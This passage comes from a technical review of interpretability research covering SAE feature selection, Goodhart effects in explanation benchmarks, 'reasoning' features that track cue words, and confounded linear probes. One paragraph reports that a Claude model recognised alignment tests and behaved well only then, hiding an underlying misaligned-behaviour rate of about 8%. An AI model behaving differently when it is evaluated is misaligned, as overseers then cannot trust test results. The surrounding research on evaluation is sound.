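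The number of texts matters more than the number of features. With 34 million features, as in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the typical maximum on 200 texts would be a little under 0.4. With 16,384 features and 2,000 texts, it would be only 0.09.

Real SAE features are not independent, and overlap between them lowers the maximum correlation because the search includes fewer distinct candidates. Sparse activity can raise it if a few texts have extreme word lengths. Suppose one of the 200 texts is a list of chemical names whose average word length is eight standard deviations above the mean of the others. A feature active only on that list would have a correlation of 0.49 with word length. If each feature had a 1-in-200 chance of being active on any given text, independently of the other texts, about 30 of the 16,384 features would be active only on the chemical list by chance.

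### What a fresh sample corrects

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one set of texts and measure its correlation with word length again on another. If the feature is unrelated to word length, the new correlation will usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. The researcher has to choose the feature before looking at the new texts, because picking the best of many features on those texts would bring the problem back.

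A fresh sample also corrects exaggerated estimates of real relationships. Suppose the true correlations between features and word length are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 200 texts, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.07. For a feature with a measured correlation of 0.30, the expected true value is then

0.30 × 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10.

We would expect about two thirds of the original correlation to disappear on new texts. This is a simple case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and measuring more texts reduces the loss.

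Another approach is to compare each feature with an artificial copy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Each copy, called a knockoff, had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. Enkhbayar then used a regression to predict the labels from the features and copies together. A feature passed if its weight exceeded its copy's by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, and 129 of the 512 passed.

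Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations, but the test cannot show that. A feature can fail because it duplicates information in other features or because the sample is too small to detect a weak link. The guarantee also depends on how well a normal distribution describes the activations, and it probably describes sparse ones poorly.

Neither remedy removes a confound. If both samples mix contracts with chat messages, a feature for legal subjects will correlate with word length in both. The correlation might be 0.8 each time, but that would only show that it is real. To find out whether the feature is related to formality, the researcher needs different texts, such as formal and informal messages about the same legal dispute. Knockoffs have the same limitation, since a feature for a film genre could pass the sentiment test if reviewers preferred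 that genre.

### Selection can still be informative

A proxy that still works on new data can be well worth using. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs at four places in two Pythia models and kept separate texts for training, labelling and testing. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active. It then selected the 150 features with the strongest over-representation from each SAE and tested whether ablating a feature harmed predictions of its token more than other predictions.

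Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the control features, which were about as active and were tested on the same tokens. The proxy therefore carried a lot of information about what the features do, even after strong selection.

Some of the other 55% may have failed because their labels are wrong, but the ablation test also misses real effects. When the experiment instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. For the larger model, the test often failed even on directions constructed to affect the token in question, so a failure in that model is weak evidence against the label.

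### When a score becomes the target

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how far a score can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. The paper studied an older kind of explanation, which highlights the words in a text that supposedly led a model to its prediction. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed. Another, sufficiency, compares its confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text.

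Both scores depend on how the model handles texts with words removed, and these texts look different from ordinary ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a full text, the highlighted words or the remainder. Their program passed full texts to the original model. It returned 100% confidence in the original prediction for the highlighted words alone, and 0% for the remainder.

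In their example, the original model is 70% confident that a film review is positive and 40% confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the detector in place, confidence without those words drops to zero and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7. The highlighted words and the prediction for the full review stay the same.

| Method of highlighting words in film reviews | Original comprehensiveness | With the detector |
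|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly highlighted words scored higher than any real method had without it. The model's accuracy on the reviews did not change.

Hsia and colleagues also got past a benchmark designed to catch a related trick, in which the highlighted words merely encode the model's answer. The benchmark measures how often a separate model can predict the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues looked up the original model's answer and highlighted the words most typical of that answer in the training data. With ten highlighted words per review, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% that the benchmark did not detect the encoding.

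These deliberate attacks show that a high score is weak evidence once someone has optimised for it, but they do not show that researchers' ordinary scores were inflated. Hsia and colleagues argue that serious attempts to raise the score on a useful benchmark should produce real progress, as they believe happened with the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

### Interpretable SAEs and useful ones

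Researchers often hope that an SAE with more interpretable features will also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a detection score like EleutherAI's. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether the output contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

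Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.298 between SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this agreement may come from sparsity. When Wang, Hu and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average τ fell to 0.17, and the data were compatible with no association.

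They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.289. Some of the gain may be a selection effect, because they tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE. After the selection, τ was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

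Nobody in the study optimised the interpretability score, so the result is not an example of Goodhart's law. The association was already weak before any selection, and the later selection used a different measure. The second comparison was also uneven, because it compared the steering scores of the selected features with an interpretability score for the whole SAE. The result is a good reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score, but it does not show what would happen to that score if it were optimised.

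### Goodhart or confounding?

The two diagnoses predict different results for features that nobody selected. If the problem is confounding by genre, word length will be a misleading proxy even for a feature picked at random. If the problem is Goodhart's law, word length will be a reasonable proxy for features in general but a worse one for those a researcher chose because they matched it.

In many of the failures described so far, such as the high AUC of "long words" for a rare feature, nobody selected or optimised anything using the proxy. Calling these failures examples of Goodhart's law would suggest that the researcher should optimise less, when the remedy is to use a different measure.

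The two problems can also occur together. A search for features that match word length will favour any feature that correlates with it through a confound. In a mixture of contracts and chat messages, for example, a feature for legal subjects will correlate with word length because contracts tend to use longer words. Researchers who choose "reasoning" features by comparing reasoning texts with other texts run the same risk.

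Even real optimisation of a proxy is sometimes harmless. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which several qualities matter but the proxy measures only some of them. If resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually pushes every unmeasured quality to its lowest possible level. Whether this makes things worse overall depends on the starting point. In one example, two qualities count equally, and maximising the first alone leads to about 4.25 for it and zero for the other. The total of about 4.25 is a loss if both qualities started at 3, but a slight gain if both started at 2.

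Specificity is a proxy of this kind for the quality of an explanation, because it leaves out sensitivity. Broadening an explanation can raise its specificity while lowering its sensitivity. Optimising specificity alone might still improve an explanation that starts out poor on both, but it would probably make a good one worse.

### The case for measurable tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in late 2025, mainly argues that researchers who avoid proxies altogether may not notice that they are making no progress. It recommends that projects use "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal. These tasks are proxies for the success of a research programme rather than for a single feature, but the reasoning about selection is similar.

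The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The numbers improved, but the researchers could not say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing a prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of text. The prediction was largely false, and results like this led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. They still regard SAEs as useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

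The Google DeepMind team considers a task good if success would make a researcher believe that the larger goal was closer. The team acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a task might diverge from its goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task that no longer measures progress toward the goal.

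A task can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing, and the post gives no rule for detecting this. In its opening example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. After researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A score of exactly zero looks suspicious, but if test recognition had only lowered the rate from 8% to 5%, the drop might have been mistaken for progress.

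As a partial answer, the post suggests testing an interpretation by using it to predict the effects of interventions. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. If a benchmark no longer measures what it was meant to, a good score on it is unlikely to come with correct predictions of this kind.

Choosing among research methods also usually inflates scores much less than choosing among features. If researchers test ten equally good methods on a noisy task, the best score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, compared with 3.93 for the best of 16,384 features. This no longer holds if researchers tune a method on the same task hundreds of times.

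*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the post, argues more broadly that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and measured performance, because the measured goal crowds out understanding. An appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already addressed a different worry, that the approach gives up breakthroughs for quick wins. The team grants that this might be true, but argues that pragmatic work and basic science are not fundamentally opposed and that part of the field should ideally continue curiosity-driven work. Its members disagree about how much priority such work deserves.

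## Do features labelled "reasoning" track reasoning or its vocabulary?

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are much more common in these traces than in ordinary text. A feature that is more active on traces might therefore encode reasoning, or only the words that go with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features of this kind in six open models and found none that met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

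### How researchers find reasoning features

Most studies use contrastive selection to find reasoning features. The researcher runs a model on reasoning traces and on other text, measures how active each SAE feature is on both, and keeps the features with the largest difference. The two collections usually differ in many ways besides reasoning. If the traces are solutions to maths problems and the other text comes from web pages, a feature for numbers or for the word "I" could rank near the top.

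Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the vocabulary instead. They compared traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems to find words that were much more frequent in the traces. They chose ten of these that they took to mark uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored all 65,536 features of an SAE on a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A feature scored highly if much of its activity fell between two tokens before and three tokens after these words, and if it responded to most of the ten. After reading passages for the top 200 features, they kept 46.

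Galichin and colleagues conclude that these features are causally linked to reasoning. When they amplified one feature, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 53.3% to 66.7%. Amplifying another made the traces 14–21% longer.

They also checked whether the features exist in Llama-3.1-8B, the model DeepSeek turned into the reasoning version. An SAE trained on Llama with general text contained none of the 46. Training it further on reasoning traces produced 4%, and switching to the reasoning model without the traces produced none. With both, 51–60% appeared. This is some evidence against the simplest vocabulary explanation, because Llama processed the same words in the traces. But reasoning training may have changed what "wait" leads the model to do next, or merely rotated the features' directions. Galichin and colleagues counted a feature as present only if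 its cosine similarity with a direction in the new SAE was at least 0.7, and they acknowledge that a rotated feature could fail this test.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also relies on vocabulary. It keeps only the features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely in the output, fewer than 1% of the total, and then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the selected features raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

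### Why a sparsity penalty might favour "wait"

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They split the activations on a reasoning trace into two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that occurs in nearly every trace, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as phrasing and choice of steps. It varies equally in many directions other than v₁, and b sets its overall size.

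Let λ be the weight of the SAE's penalty on feature activity. If the directions are all perpendicular, the best solution reduces every activity by λ/2 and sets any activity below λ/2 to zero.

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue's activity falls from 1 to 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning varies in 100 directions, its typical size along each one is 0.1, so most of these activities fall below the cutoff of 0.2, and the SAE keeps only about 1% of the squared length of the reasoning part. With four directions, it would keep about half. Ma and colleagues prove that this share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and prove a weaker bound for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Unlike feature absorption, this effect does not require one concept to be a special case of another.

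The calculation assumes the SAE already has the right directions, leaving out how training finds them. It also assumes g averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing all traces share. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theory therefore explains how an SAE could learn the cue and lose the reasoning, but it does not show whether real models have such a direction. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

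### Inserting the words into ordinary text

The experiments cover 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, collection of traces and ranking method. One collection has traces for 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other has traces for general questions. The ordinary text comes from the Pile, a large dataset of web pages, books and other documents. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activity in it.

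In most configurations they ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activity on the two collections divided by its standard deviation within them. They kept the top 100. The average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations. If activity followed a normal distribution, a feature with a d of 0.8 would be more active on a random trace than on a random ordinary text about 71% of the time. Many candidates were therefore only moderately good at distinguishing traces from ordinary text to begin with.

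For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active in the traces. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages and compared the feature's activity there with its activity on 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a three-token sequence, and classified each feature by its largest effect. They called an effect strong if d was at least 0.8, medium if it was at least 0.5 and weak if it was at least 0.2. If a feature's largest effect was below 0.2, they called the feature context-dependent.

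| Configuration | Strong | Medium | Weak | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 main configurations | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22, maths | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, maths | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, maths | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, maths | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

In the main configurations, 45–90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted words, and the range widens to 43–96% with the additional models and ranking methods. These figures include weak effects, which matter most in the older Gemma 2 models, where words alone had a strong effect on only 1–8% of the candidates. The claim that words drive most reasoning features is therefore much better supported for Gemma 3.

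Choosing the best of eight attempts exaggerates the effects a little, but with 500 passages in each group, chance would still produce a d of 0.2 in fewer than one in 100 features. Disruption could more plausibly explain the weak effects, because three odd words at the start of a passage could change many activations. The experiment compares the altered passages only with unaltered ones, not with passages that contain random extra words.

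*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the selection and injection steps for the DeepSeek model. It found 46 strong, 12 medium, 21 weak and 21 context-dependent features, almost the same as the original 46, 12, 19 and 23. This supports the measurement but not necessarily the interpretation, because injection only shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature. The same feature could also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain those words.

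### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues therefore tested the context-dependent features in a different way. They took up to 20 from each configuration and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute the idea that they track reasoning. Gemini read the passages that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

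- ordinary text with the same pattern but no reasoning, which counted against the feature if its activity exceeded half of its maximum on the traces
- paraphrases of the traces that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted against the feature if its activity stayed below 5% of that maximum

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded. It then classified the feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also found no genuine reasoning features among the 126 from the other configurations.

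Some examples are strong evidence that features labelled "reasoning" can track vocabulary instead. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B was active on "First, I need to" at the start of a solution about marbles. It was about equally active when the same phrase introduced wiping a table, and nearly inactive on a paraphrase that added up the marbles without the phrase. Another feature responded to first-person planning but not to the same steps written impersonally.

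These two features also show that "context-dependent" is a misleading name, because they passed the injection test even though they depend on wording. They probably passed because the test inserted at most three tokens in a row, and "First, I need to" is longer. The injection results may therefore understate how many features depend on fixed phrases.

### Could any feature have passed?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active elsewhere, stay inactive on text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and remain stable when a paraphrase changes the style but preserves the logic. They describe this definition as intentionally strict. The definition suits tests of the claim that a single feature encodes reasoning and nothing else, but a feature that fails it could still carry useful information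 about reasoning.

The search for counterexamples makes the standard even stricter. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes. If a feature wrongly responded to one in ten texts without reasoning, and these errors were independent, 50 texts would produce at least three errors 89% of the time. Gemini also received the results of earlier rounds, which should have improved its later attempts.

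Most features failed much faster than this. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, with an average of 2.4, or about 12 texts of each kind. Three successes in 12 attempts means that at least a quarter of the texts fooled the feature. The features were therefore easy to fool with targeted texts, but this does not show how often they would be wrong on ordinary ones.

Ma and colleagues do not report the comparison that would help most, a positive control in which a feature with a well-supported label goes through the same procedure. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature would be a reasonable choice. Gemini could describe the bridge without naming it, and write about other red bridges or other sights in San Francisco. If that feature passed, the result of zero out of 248 would be much stronger, but if it also failed, the result would reveal little about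 reasoning in particular.

Some of Gemini's counterexamples "without reasoning" are also questionable. In one, the narrator is assembling a bookshelf, has to work out which board goes at the bottom, and looks for pre-drilled holes near its edge. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Both texts involve reasoning about how to reach a goal, so a feature that responded to them could still be tracking reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues count planning as one of five kinds of reasoning.

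Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault of leaving out the reasoning. One trace worked through what an AI system needs to know about the context of a question. Its paraphrase only stated that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want, so a reasoning feature should be inactive on it. Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the final verdict, so no independent judge could reject such cases.

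These problems don't affect the verdict on feature 4010, whose counterexamples are fair. But they make the total of zero less informative than it looks, because we don't know how many of the 248 verdicts depend on texts like the bookshelf one.

### What steering adds

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

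| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

In their abstract they call these changes minimal. That is fair for feature 578 but not for feature 1053, which cut accuracy on GPQA by almost two thirds. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer, not just that it reasoned badly.

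The large drop doesn't show that feature 1053 encodes reasoning either. Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can disrupt the model, and Ma and colleagues do not report a test with a random vector of the same size. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the feature encodes reasoning, and they treat it as a supplement to their main results.

The improvements that Galichin and colleagues report are also less decisive than they seem. Steering with the best feature they tested raised accuracy on AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems, from 16 to 20. They had first tried all 46 features on another maths benchmark, MATH-500, where nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point and eight reduced it by up to four points. They then ran the full evaluation, which included MATH-500 again, on the nine best. The six features in their results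 table that lengthened or improved reasoning did better than the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, but every comparison used the same unsteered scores, so an unlucky run without steering would make all six look helpful.

Even if steering with a feature reliably improved accuracy, the feature might encode reasoning or only its vocabulary. Suppose a feature encodes only the word "wait". Amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and if the model has learned to check its work after "wait", it will also check more often. Accuracy could then rise even though the feature encodes nothing about checking. Ma and colleagues use this example to argue that steering cannot establish what a feature represents.

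The published version of Galichin and colleagues' paper does not answer this criticism. The disagreement is also less direct than it appears, because although Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they selected its features by Cohen's d and do not report how many of the 46 were among them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats the findings as compatible, since such features can change a model's reasoning traces even when tests with cue words and paraphrases cast doubt on the label "reasoning".

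### When a word starts the reasoning

The "wait" example assumes that a single word can change how a model reasons. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, before any reinforcement learning. They fixed only the first two tokens of its answers, which were a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Longer answers do not explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long but reduced accuracy.

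The effect comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and retrained the model. When its answers opened with "Chicken", the retrained model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. In other contexts, the retrained model still treated "chicken" as a bird or a food.

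This complicates the second of Ma and colleagues' conditions, that a reasoning feature should not respond to typical reasoning phrases. If a word reliably starts reasoning in a model, a feature that responds to the word could help start that reasoning. Such a feature would be a poor detector of reasoning in text, but it would do more than encode the word. Wang, Dravid and colleagues' results suggest a way to tell the difference. A feature that encodes only the word should be equally active on "Okay" anywhere, while one that helps start reasoning should be more active when "Okay" opens an answer. They studied words and training data but not individual SAE features, so we don't know whether Olmo has a feature that helps start reasoning in this way.

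### One feature or many?

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They accept that some features may mix a cue with part of the reasoning, and that a model may encode reasoning across many features or nonlinearly. A test that examines one feature at a time and requires a perfect match would not detect any of these possibilities.

Their data give some reason to doubt that there is a single general reasoning feature. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, they compared the top 100 features for maths traces with the top 100 for general questions, and only 11 to 32 appeared in both. We would expect this if the features follow vocabulary and subject matter, which differ between the two collections, but also if models use different features for algebra and for everyday decisions.

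Later in 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues looked for features for narrower kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the cue word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. They first chose one feature for each kind of reasoning and fixed the level of activity that would count as a detection. They then had a language model rewrite 100 unseen passages for each kind in two ways, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and another that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning.

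In two SAEs trained on single tokens, the backtracking feature recognised under 5% of the passages without cue words. This result, from a different model and a less open-ended test, agrees with Ma and colleagues' findings. In one of the passage-level SAEs, a single feature recognised 66%. The longer texts may also have helped, because the original passages ran to about 280–420 words, while 64 tokens leave little room for a plan to fail and change.

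The comparison somewhat favours the passage-level SAE, because the rewrites removed words that had activated the token-level features and the passages without reasoning deliberately kept some of those words. Backtracking is also the result Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasise most. Across all five kinds of reasoning, they average the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages on which it correctly stays inactive. A feature that was never active would score 50%. The ordinary token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and three versions of another passage-level design scored 59–64%.

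The feature that recognised 66% of the backtracking passages would not meet Ma and colleagues' definition, because it missed the rest. But it shows that a single feature can often recognise one kind of reasoning when the usual words are absent, which none of the token-level features in either study did reliably.

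## Do accurate probes measure their concept or something correlated with it?

If a concept usually occurs together with a nuisance variable, a probe trained for that concept can pick up both and still classify new labelled texts correctly. Being able to check a probe on such texts makes it seem safer than searching an SAE for features that are more active on reasoning traces. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy cannot reveal whether a probe has also picked up the nuisance variable, and measures how large the effect is in real probes.

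### Two perfect scores

Take formality as the concept and word length as the nuisance. Let T be 1 for a formal text and 0 for an informal one, and let N be 1 if the text has long words and 0 if it doesn't. One probe's score is exactly T. Another probe's score is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

| Text | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
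| "Sir, I beg to ask for your aid" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Absolutely unbelievable weekend, everybody!" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "ok see you at six" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every formal text above every informal one, so both have an AUC of 1. With a cutoff of 0.75, both also classify every text correctly. Testing them on more texts would not distinguish them, but editing a text would. If someone rewrites the contract in short words but keeps it formal, T stays at 1, while T + 0.5N drops from 1.5 to 1.

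Real scores are noisy, and with noise the mixed score can even be the more accurate one. Suppose both scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their AUCs then depend on how formality and word length go together in the test texts:

| Test texts | AUC of T | AUC of T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of formal texts and 10% of informal texts have long words | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Half of each have long words | 0.92 | 0.90 |
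| Only formal texts with short words and informal texts with long words | 0.92 | 0.76 |

When long words usually accompany formality, word length is extra evidence of formality. Training for accuracy on such texts would therefore favour the mixed score, which would also appear better in a test on similar texts. The mixed score does clearly worse only on texts where word length and formality don't match, and these are too rare in the first row to lower its AUC much.

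### Changing only the nuisance

Klein tested real probes by comparing their scores on texts before and after edits meant to change only the nuisance. A probe's nuisance sensitivity is the average change in its score divided by the gap between the two classes' average scores. A change counts as positive if it is in the direction expected from the training data. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net change, and a sensitivity of 1 means they move the score as far as a change of class would. The score T + 0.5N has a sensitivity of 0.5.

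The main study covers four combinations of concept and nuisance:

- good or bad service in restaurant reviews, with sentiment about the food as the nuisance
- surgeon or nurse in short biographies, with the subject's gender as the nuisance
- negative or positive sentiment in Amazon product reviews, with negation words such as "not" as the nuisance
- the same sentiment in product reviews, with first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the nuisance

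For each combination, Klein trained 70 types of linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B and on Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, the method and its settings. In the training texts, the nuisance agreed with the concept 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 90%, for example, nine in ten reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. It swapped pronouns and first names in the biographies and replaced phrases such as "doesn't work" with "fails" in the product reviews. Two language models, including the one that made the edits, then judged each pair without being told which text was edited or what should have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the concept had stayed the same and the text still read well. The nuisance also had to have changed, and for the product reviews Klein checked this with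 a word list. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 41% for restaurant reviews to 93% for biographies. As a control, Klein used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms.

The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of probes trained at 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
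|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" probes' scores 54% to 83% of the way from one class to the other. The best of these probes had an AUC of 0.966, which most researchers would take as a sign that it measured service. Placebo edits typically moved scores only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes, so the probes were not reacting to just any change in wording.

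Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the activations contain nothing about the concept. This does not explain the accuracy of Klein's probes, because they are all linear and were tested on separate texts. The service probes measured both service and the nuisance. When an edit changed only the service, the scores of the most accurate probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap.

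Klein also could not have found the less sensitive probes by choosing those with slightly higher accuracy. Among probes with competitive AUCs, the rank correlation between AUC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the combination and the model.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Comparing the two product-review nuisances separates the effect of the training sample from that of ordinary language. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with sentiment 90% of the time, the typical sensitivity was higher for first-person wording (0.12–0.17) than for negation (0.05–0.06).

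A researcher who lists only the confounds that usually accompany a concept could miss the one that affects the probe. For example, the informal messages in a dataset might happen to come from people who use short words, and a formality probe trained on that dataset would learn the coincidence as readily as a correlation that holds in general.

When the nuisance agreed with the concept only half the time, most of the directional effect disappeared. The most accurate probes had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for occupation and for both kinds of product review. For service, sensitivities on Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Shifts on individual reviews were also larger than these averages suggest, because increases and decreases partly cancel. On Qwen, the typical net shift for service was 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25.

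The service probes stayed somewhat sensitive to food quality because the model's activations for the two properties overlap. The direction that separates good from bad service had a cosine similarity of 0.65–0.83 with the direction that separates good from bad food. Balancing the training data removes the correlation between the properties in the texts, but the two directions still overlap, so a probe that uses one will pick up part of the other.

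### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers often cannot collect balanced data, so Klein also looked for a better way to choose among probes trained at 90% agreement. The most useful rule was to compute the AUC only on texts where the concept and nuisance disagree, as in the last row of the noise example. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

| Concept and nuisance (Qwen) | Highest ordinary AUC | Highest AUC where they disagree | Same rule, with nuisance-removing probes added |
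|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The last column also allows probes trained after subtracting the nuisance direction from the activations. On average, the choices in the last two columns reduce AUC by at most 0.012. The improvement is large for occupation, but the "service" score still moves by a third of the gap when only the food changes, so it is a poor measure of service.

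The rule also has a weakness. A score of −N ranks every text in the disagreeing group correctly, even though it measures only the reversed nuisance. Klein therefore treats the result as a stress test, not a measure of validity.

Computing the AUC only where concept and nuisance disagree can still expose a bad failure. In another experiment, Klein trained probes for toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges rejected most of the edits, so the results from those edits are weak, but this AUC doesn't depend on them. At 90% agreement, the most accurate probes had an overall AUC of about 0.93 or 0.94. Where concept and nuisance disagreed, their AUC was 0.29–0.43, which is below chance. They usually gave a harmless comment that mentioned one of these groups a higher toxicity score than a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

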